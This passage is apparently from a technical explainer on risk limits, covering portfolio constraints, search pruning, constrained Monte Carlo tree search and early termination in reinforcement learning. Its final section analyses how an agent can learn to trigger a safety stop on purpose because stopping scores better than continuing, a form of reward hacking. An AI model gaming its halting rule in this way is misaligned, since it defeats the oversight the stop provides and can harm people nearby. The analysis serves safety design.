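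The gap between the two kinds of limit is much larger. In the table's setting, price-weighted losses in the worst states are 2.13 times as large under the probability limit as under the expected-loss limit. This ratio is between 2 and 10 in many of the cases the paper treats as realistic. It rises with a longer horizon or a tighter cap on expected loss, and falls when the investor is more averse to risk. For the most cautious investor over three months, it is only 1.01 to 1.08.

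The remedy also works without the price weights. *Comparison of Various Risk Measures for an Optimal Portfolio* (Meral, 2019) describes a version that limits the ordinary expected shortfall and has the same three regions. In the bad states, wealth again lies between that of an investor without a limit and that of one who insures against every loss.

### Does checking more often help?

Basak and Shapiro's main model applies the limit once, to wealth at the end of the year. One objection is that real institutions measure their risk repeatedly. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (Chen, Stadje and Zhang, 2020) describes two papers that address this. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) applied the limits continuously, assuming that the mix of assets stays fixed over the period for which the institution calculates its risk, and found that VaR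 and expected shortfall led to the same strategy. Shi and Werker (2012) found numerically that re-evaluating the limit several times greatly reduced the difference between the two strategies in the worst states.

If the return over the period follows a normal distribution, the 1% VaR is the loss at 2.33 standard deviations below the mean return, and the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is at 2.67. Because the mix of assets is fixed, the investor can change only the size of the position and can't push extra losses into the last 1%, so a limit on one measure also limits the other.

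Basak and Shapiro, by contrast, report that repeating the limit does not change the structure of their solution. The fixed mix probably explains part of the disagreement, since their investor can trade between checks and so reshape the distribution of losses.

Frequent checks help a planner when losses build up gradually and leave time to react. They wouldn't distinguish plan A from plan B if each loss arrives in a single sudden step, because the probability of a loss above 100 would be the same in both plans at every check before that step.

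### When an expected-loss limit does no better

The remedy also depends on the optimiser's objective. Chen and colleagues replace the investor with a limited-liability company that owes a debt D. Its shareholders receive whatever remains of its assets X after it pays the debt, which is max(X − D, 0). They can't receive less than zero, so once assets fall below D, further losses don't affect them.

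Without any limit, the company plans to have no assets in the worst states in exchange for a larger surplus in the good ones. A VaR limit and a limit on expected loss both make these defaults rarer. Chen and colleagues call the second an expected-shortfall constraint, but it is the same price-weighted limit that Basak and Shapiro use. In the defaults that remain, the company still has no assets and its creditors receive nothing.

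Chen and colleagues prove that, for every limit α on probability, there is a cap ε on expected loss that produces exactly the same portfolio. For example, with an interest rate of 5%, a price of risk of 0.4 and a one-year threshold of 0.9 times initial assets, a 1% limit on probability matches a cap on expected loss of about 2.3% of initial assets by their formula.

This equivalence holds only if the regulator's threshold is not too far above the debt. Without a limit, the company always ends with either nothing or assets above a certain level, which is somewhat higher than D. The threshold must not exceed that level. Chen and colleagues say thresholds in practice are often at or near the debt, so this condition is not unusual. With a higher threshold, the two limits can lead to different portfolios, though the company still ends with nothing in the very worst states under an expected-loss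 limit.

The two results differ because the optimisers have different preferences. Basak and Shapiro's investor values every dollar in a bad state, and values it more as wealth falls. Once the limit depends on the size of losses, the investor therefore spreads protection across the bad states. The company's shareholders gain nothing from partial protection, so the company can comply by failing completely in a small set of states.

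A planner with a capped value function is in a similar position to the company, because losses beyond the cap don't affect its objective. An expected-loss limit would restrict its average loss, if the limit counts full losses rather than capped ones. But the planner could still concentrate those losses in a few extreme failures. With a limit of 1 on the expected excess over 100, plan A passes, and so does a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million.

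## What does a search miss when it drops a branch at a large loss?

The search misses everything that comes after the loss. A large gain may follow, or a far larger loss, and the search treats both cases alike.

The plans in the previous section came with their losses already worked out. A planner usually has to find the losses by searching through sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. With two possible actions at each step, there are 8 sequences of three steps and 256 sequences of eight. The planner therefore has to prune the search tree, dropping some branches without examining them fully.

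### Pruning that cannot change the decision

Some search methods drop a branch only after finding an alternative that is at least as good. Alpha-beta search, a classic method for games such as chess, works this way. Suppose a player has a move that guarantees at least 3 points. While examining a different move, the search finds a reply that would hold the player to 2. That is enough to reject the move, so the search skips the opponent's other replies, however large a loss they would cause.

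Branch and bound uses similar reasoning for problems without an opponent. It calculates the best total that a branch could still reach, and drops the branch if that total is no better than that of the best complete path found so far.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives a general definition of exact search. The search uses as little computation as it can on average, subject to

L(δ(H), θ) = 0 for every θ consistent with H.

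Here H is everything the search has computed so far, δ(H) is the decision it makes from H, θ is one way the remaining facts could turn out, and L is the value lost by not making the best decision. In other words, nothing in the unexamined branches could make another decision better.

### What a fixed limit leaves out

A fixed loss limit does not have this guarantee. The table shows a small tree with three paths of two steps each, and a search that stops when any step loses 70 or more. The search counts the loss that triggered the stop but nothing after it.

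| Path | First step | Second step | True total | Total the search counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | −70 | +140 | +70 | −70 |
| Steady | −20 | −20 | −40 | −40 |
| Disaster | −70 | −1,000 | −1,070 | −70 |

The search picks the steady path, which is 110 worse than the rebound path. It also avoids the disaster path, but only because the steady path scores higher. If the steady path is blocked, the search scores the other two equally, and choosing between them at random gives an average result of −500.

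Branch and bound would handle this tree correctly. Suppose it is given an upper limit of 140 on the gain from any step. After a loss of 70 with one step left, a path could still reach +70, which beats the steady path's −40, so the search continues. It could drop the branch only after a first loss of 180 or more. With three steps left, the first loss would have to be at least 460. The safe cut-off therefore depends on the best alternative and on how much the planner could still gain, but a fixed loss limit doesn't adjust for either.

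However, the exact method needs a reliable bound on future gains, and it can drop few branches if that bound is loose. Applying a fixed limit requires only the current loss.

If every step has a cost and none brings a gain, a path's total cost can only rise. A search can then safely drop any path that already costs more than a complete alternative. The penalty cap in Kolobov and colleagues' model is safe for a similar reason, because the planner can always give up at a cost of D. A limit that is not based on an available alternative can still leave the planner with several paths above the limit and no way to rank them.

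### How people prune

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people stop planning when they come to a large loss. They suspected that people use a shortcut like this because exact pruning still takes a lot of work and requires information people rarely have.

The 46 volunteers moved between six states, which appeared as boxes on a screen. From each box, one key always led to one particular box and a second key to another. Each move brought a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a large loss. The large loss was 70 pence for 15 volunteers, 100 for 16 and 140 for 15.

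Participants practised the layout until they could reach a target box in nine trials out of ten. They then learned the payoffs and tried to earn as much as possible in sequences of two to eight moves. On half of the trials, they had to enter the last two to four moves together without feedback, so they couldn't react to each result.

In the −140 group, pruning at the large loss cost participants nothing, because an equally good sequence always avoided it. For example, the best total from one box with three moves left was −20 pence. Participants could get it by losing 140 and then winning 140 back, with a small loss on the way, or by avoiding both large amounts. In the −70 group, the path through the large loss from the same box was worth +50 pence, so anyone who avoided it gave up 70 pence.

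Huys and colleagues fitted a series of models to the choices:

- The look-ahead model evaluates every sequence to the end.
- The discount model stops with probability γ at each step and counts everything beyond as zero.
- The pruning model has two stopping probabilities, γ_S after a large loss and γ_G after any other move.
- The best model adds a learned attraction to boxes that usually led to gains, even when too few moves remained to collect them.

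In the pruning model, the value of a move with payoff r is

Q = r + (1 − γ) × (best value available afterwards),

where γ is γ_S if r is the large loss and γ_G otherwise.

The full look-ahead model gave the higher value to the participant's actual choice 77% of the time, and the best model did so 91% of the time. More flexible models normally fit better, but models with separate stopping probabilities still did better on a score that penalises extra parameters. The estimated γ_S was higher than the estimated γ_G for 14 of 15 participants in the −70 group, 12 of 16 in the −100 group and 14 of 15 in the −140 group.

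In *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (2022), Faulkner, Huys and colleagues used the same task with a large loss of 140. They estimated γ_S at about 0.6 in healthy participants, slightly higher than in the 2012 study.

With γ_S = 0.6 and no general pruning, the rebound path in the small tree would be worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, which is still better than the steady path's −40. The steady path would be worth more only if γ_S were above about 0.79. The disaster path would be worth −470, so the planner could easily distinguish it from the rebound path. A search that stops only some of the time still takes some account of what follows a loss, much like a planner that allows for a stop that sometimes fails.

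### Pruning when it costs money

Participants sometimes went through a large loss to reach a larger gain. With three moves left, people in the −70 group could find the path worth +50, but they tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence. The pruning model can produce this difference without changing its stopping probabilities, because the two kinds of pruning combine differently at different depths.

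Huys and colleagues found no sign that people pruned less when pruning lost them more income. Giving each group its own parameters didn't improve the model enough to justify the added complexity. The −70 group therefore lost the most income, since the largest gains in that group lay beyond the loss. The researchers concluded that pruning is a reflex triggered by the loss, whether or not it helps.

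Loss aversion doesn't seem to explain the pruning. To test whether people looked at the whole sequence but gave losses more weight than gains, the researchers let the model weight each payoff separately. Participants did treat the large loss as about 1.4 times as important as an equal gain, but the model still needed a separate parameter for pruning. Faulkner and colleagues found the opposite weighting, with the large gain counting roughly three times as much as the large loss, and their participants still pruned.

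The 2012 study also found that people with more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses, although all the participants were healthy. Faulkner and colleagues compared 30 people with depression, none of them taking antidepressants, with 31 healthy people. They found no difference in pruning between the groups and no link between pruning and the severity of depression. The samples were small and the depression was mostly mild or moderate, so the study can't rule out a small difference or one that appears in severe depression. It also used only the −140 payoff, where pruning doesn't lose people any money. The study therefore confirms that people prune, but the evidence that they still do so when it loses them money comes from the 2012 study.

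### Could pruning at a loss be rational?

In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) argue that pruning at large losses can be a sensible use of limited time. In their model, a planner looks some steps ahead and uses rough values from past experience for whatever lies beyond. Before examining a branch further, it estimates how much doing so would improve its final choice on average. It continues only if that improvement is worth more than the time needed.

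For a branch that currently looks worse than the best path, the value of another look has the form

s × [φ(d) − d × Φ(−d)].

Here s is the standard deviation of the change that the look could make to the branch's estimated value, and d is the gap between the branch and the best path, divided by s. φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. Suppose the best path is worth −40 and s is 100.

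| Current estimate for the branch | Value of another look |
|---|---|
| −70 | 26.7 |
| −140 | 8.3 |
| −340 | 0.04 |

If a look must be worth more than 10 to justify the time it takes, the planner examines the branch at −70 and drops the other two. But if the best alternative were also worth −140, another look at the −140 branch would be worth 39.9, and the planner would examine it. A larger loss makes pruning more likely, but the cut-off depends on the value of the alternatives, as in branch and bound. Unlike branch and bound, this planner risks a wrong decision to save time.

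A rational planner of this kind does not try to find out exactly how bad a rejected branch is, because only the chance that the branch is better than the current choice could change the decision. It does have a reason to look for severe losses on the path it intends to take, because finding one could make it switch. A fixed limit stops the search at the same loss whether the planner is about to reject the path or take it.

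Sezener and colleagues' simulations reproduced several patterns in the 2012 data, including better choices when the large loss was smaller. They take the data to mean that people prune less when pruning would discard the best sequence. Huys and colleagues instead attribute the difference between groups to the payoffs and argue that the tendency to prune stayed the same.

The shortest sequences seem to favour the reflex account. With two moves there are only four sequences to compare, and the simulated planner usually found the best one, but people often failed to choose it if it contained a large loss. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people may stop before using all the effort available to them, and say that further experiments are needed to establish whether people plan this way.

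### Tree search with a limit on cost

Machine planners that use Monte Carlo tree search have the same problem. The most common version, UCT, repeatedly simulates the action with the highest sum of average simulated return and a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often. Sezener and colleagues point out that this steers the search away from simulations with low returns, even when they would help it choose a better action. Low-return branches therefore get fewer simulations even without a loss limit.

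Several newer planners add such a limit by solving a constrained MDP, but they treat branches above the limit in very different ways.

*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that keeps a curve of possible trade-offs between expected cost and expected reward at each point in the tree. It removes a trade-off only if some mix of the others has no higher cost and no lower reward, so this pruning can't remove a useful option if the planner's estimates are right.

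Like the delivery robot that took the ramp on 60% of trips, the planner can sometimes choose an action whose expected cost is above the limit, as long as the average stays within it. If every action is above the limit, it takes the one with the lowest expected cost. With a limit of 10, it would choose an action with an expected cost of 20 over one with an expected cost of 2,000.

Threshold UCT also adjusts the cost limit after a chance outcome. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of leading to a further cost of 20 and otherwise costs nothing, so its expected cost is 10. If the bad outcome occurs, the planner raises the remaining limit to 20, and if the good outcome occurs, it lowers the limit to zero. The planner can then keep comparing options after the bad outcome without exceeding the average cost it planned for.

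Kurečka and colleagues compared Threshold UCT with two older planners on grids with traps and on a model of Manhattan traffic, in about 4,000 configurations. RAMCP ignores costs while building the tree and applies the limit only when it chooses an action. On large grids with a limit above zero, it met the limit in at most half of the configurations, compared with 80–100% for Threshold UCT. CC-POMCP penalises cost at a rate that it adjusts as it searches. In Manhattan, it met the limit more often than Threshold UCT, whose average cost was within the limit in about 74% of configurations. But CC-POMCP did so mainly by refusing almost all jobs, and its reward was up to ten times lower.

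### Cutting branches above the limit

*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) first trains a safety critic in a detailed simulator. The critic is a group of neural networks that predict future cost. During planning, the search adds the cost along the current path to the critic's prediction and cuts the branch if the sum exceeds the limit.

In the example with a limit of 10, the search would allow the 50% gamble because its expected loss is 10. At the bad outcome, the predicted loss would be 20, so the search would cut every continuation and give no information about how to limit the damage in the scenario where that matters most. The published algorithm also has no step for choosing between continuations with losses of 20 and 2,000 when both are above the limit.

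The training method makes a similar distinction. Parthasarathy and colleagues call a state "cost-non-critical" if all its actions are within the limit or all are above it, because the choice of action there doesn't affect whether the planner breaks the limit. They want the training data to concentrate on the other states. This helps the critic find the boundary but gives low priority to differences in severity beyond it.

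The search makes an exception when the critic's networks disagree by more than a set amount. It then treats their prediction as unreliable, ignores it and keeps the branch. This prevents the planner from dropping unfamiliar branches on weak evidence, but it can also keep dangerous ones. In one test, requiring close agreement made the search ignore most predictions, and average cost went over the limit. With a looser requirement, average cost stayed within the limit.

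If the critic overestimates the cost of a branch, the search cuts the branch and may never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. Underestimates can be corrected, because the simulated agent tries the branch, incurs the cost and provides data for the next round of training. Parthasarathy and colleagues accept that uncorrected overestimates can make the planner overcautious.

Cutting branches greatly reduced the search needed in the C-MCTS tests, in which a rover collects rocks of unknown quality and each sensor reading adds 1 towards a cost limit. With 1,024 simulations per decision, C-MCTS earned more than the older CC-POMCP method did with about a million. The rewards were 13.93 against 13.72 on a small grid and 7.14 against 5.26 on a larger one. C-MCTS also broke the cost limit less often. The simulation counts leave out the computation needed to train the critic beforehand and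 to run it during each C-MCTS simulation.

Neither set of tests shows how the planners would deal with a rare but severe loss. The loss is 1 for every sensor reading, the same for every trap that causes damage, and 0.1 for every late job in Manhattan. A planner can do well on these problems by counting violations, without distinguishing small from large ones.

### Penalising the worst cases

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, argue that limits on average cost don't protect against rare severe losses. (They also describe Threshold UCT as cutting branches above a hard cap, which is closer to what C-MCTS does.) Their planner, CVaR-MCTS, limits the average cost in the worst cases instead. It scores each action roughly as

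reward estimate − λ × (CVaR estimate − remaining budget),

with allowances for uncertainty in both estimates. The weight λ rises when the CVaR estimate is over budget. An action above the limit stays in the tree with a lower score, and a worse tail lowers the score further. The search can therefore still distinguish a cost of 20 from a cost of 2,000 if its simulations include both.

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) puts risk into the objective by using the entropic risk measure, which is (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)] for a loss Z and a positive constant β. The exponential gives large losses extra weight, with no cutoff above which losses are ignored.

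Both approaches depend on the search actually finding the severe outcomes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the true CVaR is within ε of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the estimate meets the limit and the search has visited each node at least

N = 4 ln(2/δ) / (q²ε²)

times. This is the version for a single cost of at most 1 per step, with q as the fraction of worst cases. For the worst 5% of cases, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is about 590,000 visits per node. For the worst 1%, it is nearly 15 million. The bound is sufficient rather than necessary, so fewer visits may be enough in practice. Still, Threshold UCT averaged only about 270 to 1,040 simulations per decision in its tests, spread over the whole tree.

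Zhang and colleagues' second planner, W-MCTS, allows for this shortage of data by adding a safety margin to the CVaR estimate. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state, so halving it takes four times as many visits. They report that in simulated environments both planners controlled tail risk better than existing methods and earned more reward. The margin keeps the planner from relying on estimates for branches it has barely explored, but it also lowers those branches' scores, so they may stay unexplored unless the planner reserves some simulations for them.

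## What does a reinforcement learner miss when training stops at the limit?

When training stops at the limit, the learner gets no experience of what happens beyond it. It can learn to avoid crossing the limit, but it can't learn how to contain the damage after a crossing or which crossings are the worst.

This gap can be harder to fill than a dropped branch in a search tree, because a planner has a model of the world and can return to the branch later. Many reinforcement learners have no such model and learn only from their training episodes. If those episodes end at the limit, the learner gets no data about what happens beyond it.

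### Why engineers end episodes early

*DeepMimic* (2018) describes a method for teaching simulated characters to copy human movements. An episode ends when a body part such as the torso or head touches the ground, and the character receives no reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling and keeps the training data useful. An untrained character falls constantly, so without the rule most of the early data would show it struggling on the ground, and the neural network would use much of its capacity on hopeless positions.

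Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid that had to move forward without falling. They used TD3, a standard algorithm, and their own extension of it. Both algorithms learned to move when a fall ended the episode, and neither succeeded without the rule.

### The early-terminated MDP

To study the rule mathematically, Sun and colleagues start from a constrained MDP with a fixed number of steps H and a bound C on total cost. They add a running total b of the cost so far and an absorbing state s_e, which the agent can't leave. While b is at most C, the process runs as before. Once b exceeds C, the agent moves to s_e and receives a termination reward r_e:

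r′(s,b,a) = r(s,a) if b ≤ C, and r_e if b > C.

Their Proposition 1 states that, if r_e is low enough, the best policy in this early-terminated MDP is also the best in the constrained one. This holds because a policy that stays within the limit goes through the same states and earns the same reward in both problems, while a policy that breaks the limit earns only its rewards up to that point plus r_e. Suppose the best permitted policy earns 50 and a forbidden one earns 80 before the violation. Any r_e below −30 then makes the permitted policy better.

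The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result. With random outcomes, the two problems can have different optimal policies, because a bound on expected cost allows occasional violations, while a very low r_e penalises every one.

The proof requires r_e to be low, but r_e doesn't have to reflect the actual harm. It is a penalty for stopping, and it is the same for every violation. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues set it to −10 in mazes and −1 elsewhere. Lower values produced more cautious policies, with lower cost and lower reward.

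A designer can make the termination reward depend to some extent on severity. In *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) train a drone to choose how fast to fly through clutter. When an episode ends, they penalise the drone in proportion to the square of its speed, so a fast crash counts for more than a slow one. They found this penalty hard to learn from because it is rare and noisy.

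### How much training the rule saves

Sun and colleagues measure the saving by regret, which is how much less reward a learner collects while learning than the best policy would. They consider a deterministic problem with a set S of states, where the learner incurs a cost only when it enters a subset S_c of unsafe states. They also assume that no unsafe state leads back to a safe one.

Early termination merges all the unsafe states into one absorbing state, which leaves |S| − |S_c| + 1 states to learn about. Worst-case regret in such problems grows in proportion to the number of states. Corollary 1 concludes that some learner for the early-terminated problem satisfies

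(worst-case regret without termination) / (worst-case regret with it) ≥ |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1).

If 30 of 100 states are unsafe, the ratio is 100/71, or about 1.4. If 90 are unsafe, it rises to 100/11, or about 9. The ratio leaves out the added benefit of shorter episodes. But it compares worst cases, so a particular task may benefit less.

The assumption that unsafe states are final matters because an agent that can do nothing useful after a violation loses nothing by skipping the rest of the episode. But a robot that has fallen over can often get up. A good action would then make a difference in some of the 30 merged states, and the ratio doesn't count the value of learning it.

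### Limited state visitation

Sun and colleagues say the main drawback is limited state visitation. They illustrate it with an agent that moves at random from the centre of a map crossed by lines of lava. The agent wanders widely if it can ignore the lava, but visits a much smaller area around its starting point if touching lava ends the episode.

They are mainly concerned that the learner sees too little of the safe part of the map and may not know how to avoid the lava when it reaches an unfamiliar place. They don't think it needs to know what lies past the lava, because an ideal policy would never go there.

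### Why unvisited states get no training

That ignorance follows directly from how a learner updates its policy. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's settings θ in small steps that increase the expected total reward J. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction of each step:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d^π(s) Σₐ Q^π(s,a) ∇π_θ(a|s).

Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. The inner sum shows how the policy's reward would change if it altered its action probabilities in s. The outer sum weights this by the visitation density d^π(s), which *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) defines as

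d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

This is the share of time that the policy spends in s, with later steps discounted.

Suppose a robot falls at step 50, γ is 0.99, and the episode continues indefinitely with the robot on the ground. Fallen states then have about 60% of the total weight (0.99⁵⁰). The rule in *DeepMimic* prevents this excess of data from fallen states. If the fall ends the episode, those states have zero weight and their terms drop out of the gradient, however large the losses there would have been. The absorbing state still has weight, but it contributes nothing to the gradient because no action has any effect there.

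The learner can still become good at avoiding the limit, since it learns which actions lead to r_e, but it gets no practice beyond the limit. If it stored separate action probabilities for every state, those for fallen states would keep their initial values. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so practice at walking also changes what the robot would do on the ground. Its behaviour there depends on generalisation from states it has visited, and there is no training data to show whether the change helps.

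TD3 learns from a store of past transitions, so its updates don't follow this formula exactly, but the gap is the same because the store contains no transitions from beyond the limit.

The gap can be smaller when the limit applies to a running total, such as accumulated damage. A robot that reaches its damage limit halfway along a corridor has probably been in that corridor before while still under the limit. It lacks training only in states it can't reach within the limit, such as lying on its back.

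### Mazes, Safety-Gym and context models

Because the learner visits only a limited range of states, Sun and colleagues added a context model to TD3. This small recurrent network summarises the last few states, actions and rewards for the networks that choose and evaluate actions. The idea comes from meta-learning, in which a system learns to adapt to new tasks. Sun and colleagues treat each starting state as a separate task, hoping that what the system learns in one part of the map will carry over to another.

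They tested it in mazes 16 units wide. The agent started at the centre and had 32 steps to reach a goal at the edge without touching lava. It earned a reward of 30 for each step at the goal and lost 0.1 for each step elsewhere. The comparison included two methods for constrained MDPs: CPO, which restricts the predicted cost at each policy update, and PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises cost at an adjustable rate.

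| Method | Success in the easy maze | Success in the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| TD3 with context model and early termination | 10/10 | 8/10 |

Two further tasks came from Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. A point robot could incur a total cost of up to 25 by entering dangerous regions, and a car could incur up to 50. Sun and colleagues simplified the rule by ending the episode at the first cost of any size. In their learning curves, their method combined the highest final reward with low cost. In the car task, the simplified rule also gave higher reward and lower cost than a version that tracked the remaining budget.

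The context model was most useful where visitation was most limited, doing much better than plain TD3 with a fixed starting point. Sun and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation, because the maze doesn't require memory. However, the context model also beat plain TD3 on 13 of 16 general control benchmarks, so its benefits aren't specific to early termination. It receives no data from beyond the limit, and none of these experiments tested how the agent would behave there.

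Sun and colleagues describe an agent that starts inside a rectangle and has a budget that allows it to cross the boundary once. If the episode ends at the first cost, the agent never learns what to do outside. They say such a problem requires the full version of the method, which keeps track of the budget.

These results are from 2021, and the rival methods were already several years old. Early termination has since become one of the standard baselines. *OmniSafe* (2023), a toolkit for safe reinforcement learning, includes an early-terminated version of an established algorithm in its benchmark. More recent work on humanoid robots examines what happens after a violation, which the maze experiments did not cover.

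### Stopping on predicted risk

A rule can also stop an episode before any violation happens, which moves the edge of the training data further back. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to estimate the probability p that an action will lead to an unsafe state. Nobody can easily confirm that an action never leads to harm, so they have no reliable examples of safe actions. Instead, the classifier learns to tell actions in episodes that ended badly from actions in general. If its output is F, the estimated risk is

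p = F/(1 − F).

F is restricted to between 0 and 0.5, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The episode ends when p for the next action exceeds a threshold η, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

The threshold determines how much of a dangerous episode the learner sees. Zhang and Guo assume that risk rises in a straight line from p₀ at the start to 1 at the violation, H steps later. The learner then completes about

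T = H(η − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

steps, rounded down. If H is 100 and p₀ is 0.1, a threshold of 0.9 allows 88 steps and a threshold of 0.5 allows only 44. A lower threshold should prevent more violations during training. But the learner then also misses the steps just before the violation, when the robot might still have saved itself.

As with the safety critic in C-MCTS, false alarms can be hard to correct, because the robot never tries the actions that triggered them. Like other limits on probability, the threshold also does not reflect severity.

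Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, with three runs for each, and counted a fall as a violation. The method earned high rewards with few violations. It performed about as well as a method that learns a model of the environment and clearly better than two that don't. Zhang and Guo also subtracted a penalty for predicted risk from the reward at every step, so early stopping may not be the only reason for these results.

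### What trained policies do beyond the limit

Researchers can test directly how a policy generalises by placing it in a state past the limit and observing what it does. Most of the evidence comes from humanoid robots, because their training episodes often end when they fall, even though a fallen robot can still act.

*StableMimic* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several policies on a simulated humanoid. Each policy received the same 100 pushes, of 525 to 575 newtons for a fifth of a second, and was allowed to continue after the fall. One policy could only track a reference motion, using the method that *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) developed for copying human movement. The others could also recover. For example, the policy from *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) had started some training episodes in fallen poses, so it had visited those states during training. The last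 three columns cover the three seconds after the fall began.

| Policy | Recoveries | Distance moved by limbs | High-end joint torque | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | 0/100 | 39.0 m | 63.7 N·m | 4.10 kJ |
| BFM-Zero | 94/100 | 18.4 m | 31.9 N·m | 0.89 kJ |
| *KungfuAthleteBot* | 100/100 | 16.2 m | 37.4 N·m | 0.90 kJ |
| Wu and colleagues | 100/100 | 13.8 m | 19.6 N·m | 0.61 kJ |

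The tracking-only policy thrashed after falling, apparently because it was still tracking a motion that it could no longer match. It used almost seven times as much energy as Wu and colleagues' policy, and they consider large, fast limb movements a risk to the robot and anyone nearby.

An untrained response can therefore increase the loss when a stop fails. In the earlier example with three scenarios, the extreme scenario had a loss of 5,000 and contributed 1.18 to the expected loss if the stop failed one time in ten. If the untrained response doubled that loss to 10,000, the contribution would rise to 2.18. A planner that estimates the loss using a model of a well-behaved machine would miss this increase.

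This comparison can't show that early termination caused the thrashing, because the older policies each kept their original training procedure and so differed in many other ways too.

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stubborn*, come closest to a direct test. They argue that ending an episode as soon as the tracking error passes a threshold keeps a robot from learning to recover. Under their own rule, a robot past the threshold has a 0.5% chance of termination at each step, which gives it about four seconds on average to get back up. They compared this rule with a variant that had no grace period and presumably ended each episode at the threshold, though they don't define it in detail.

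Each policy then had to recover from 40 strong pushes during a dance. Yang and colleagues counted a recovery if the robot's body returned to within a set distance of the reference motion.

| Required accuracy | Without the grace period | With the grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.15 m | 55% | 90% |
| Within 0.25 m | 62.5% | 100% |

Training past the limit evidently helped, but the policy without the grace period still recovered more than half the time. Generalisation may explain some of those recoveries. Some pushes may also have unbalanced the robot without knocking it down, so it may have recovered without passing the limit. The test used a single dance and apparently one training run for each rule, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

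Yang and colleagues also tried removing the error threshold altogether. The average error in body position rose from 48.9 to 56.3 mm, and the policy seemed to replace difficult movements with easier ones. This supports the original case for early termination, since letting the robot continue indefinitely past the threshold made it worse at its main task.

*HIPC* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A humanoid recovered from 53% of falls with the complete method and from none when the researchers removed the recovery training. It also recovered from none when they kept that training but changed either how the robot represented its heading or how it processed its recent history, so practice beyond the limit may be necessary but not sufficient.

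*RoboRecover* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It tested six robot policies from their normal starting positions and again partway through a task that had gone off course. All six succeeded at least 85% of the time from the normal start, but none succeeded more than 64% of the time after a deviation. One fell from 99% to 48%. The benchmark doesn't test early termination, but it shows that success under normal conditions is a poor guide to recovery.

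Many designers of humanoid robots already relax termination rules so that robots can keep learning after a failure. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) describes training in which some robots get three seconds to stand up before instability can end the episode. *ROOF* (2026) describes later training stages that switch off some termination rules so that practice can continue after a failed attempt.

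There are still few direct tests, and only the comparison by Yang and colleagues comes close to changing the termination rule alone. None of these studies sorts violations by severity, so they don't show whether an untrained policy does worst in the scenarios where the loss is greatest.

### Forgetting the limit itself

A learner can also forget dangers that it did meet in training. As it gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, it collects fewer new examples, and later updates can overwrite what the network learned from the old ones. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) reports that deep reinforcement learners tend to return periodically to catastrophic states for this reason, even in toy problems. The paper's remedy is a separate "fear" model that predicts the probability of an imminent catastrophe and lowers the estimated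 value of any action that seems to lead to one. With this model, the learner solved test environments that it could not otherwise solve and did better on several Atari games.

*Trial without Error* (2017) tested whether forgetting was the cause. The researchers trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong while an overseer blocked its catastrophic actions, so they could count attempts without letting any succeed. The agent kept attempting a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, or once every 100 episodes. These attempts became less frequent only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, so that the network stopped changing. This suggests that the attempts were not due just to the policy choosing actions partly at random.

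Early termination doesn't remove this problem, because a learner that rarely comes near the limit has few recent examples of how to avoid it. In a simulator, a lapse only ends an episode, but a robot that keeps learning after deployment would have to rely on its physical stop. If the stop failed, the robot would be in a state it had never trained for.

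## Does the agent learn to avoid the harm or the stop?

The agent learns to avoid the stop if stopping scores worse than carrying on, and it learns to avoid the harm only if the harm itself lowers its reward. A designer who relies on a halting rule to discourage harm therefore has to check the value of stopping.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and its goal is 20 steps away, so reaching the goal gives a total of −20. The rule ends the episode when the robot does something dangerous, which it could do on its first step. Stopping there gives a total of −1 + r_e, where r_e is the termination reward. If r_e is zero, the total is −1, and the best policy is to trigger the rule at once. Stopping on the first step is worse than reaching the goal only if r_e is below −19.

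A termination reward such as −10 would work only from some positions. If the goal is 5 steps away, carrying on gives −5 and stopping gives −11, so the robot carries on. If the goal is 20 steps away, carrying on gives −20, so stopping is the better choice. A fixed termination reward can therefore look adequate in easy tests and still lead the robot to trigger the rule from the hardest starting positions.

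This calculation leaves out the harm. If the robot can trigger the rule by heading for either a wall or a person, both score −1 + r_e. Deliberate triggering also gives the stop more chances to fail. In the earlier example with three scenarios, the rule triggered in 2.2% of jobs, so a stop that failed one time in ten would fail in about one job in 450. If the machine triggered the rule in every job, the stop would fail in one job in ten.

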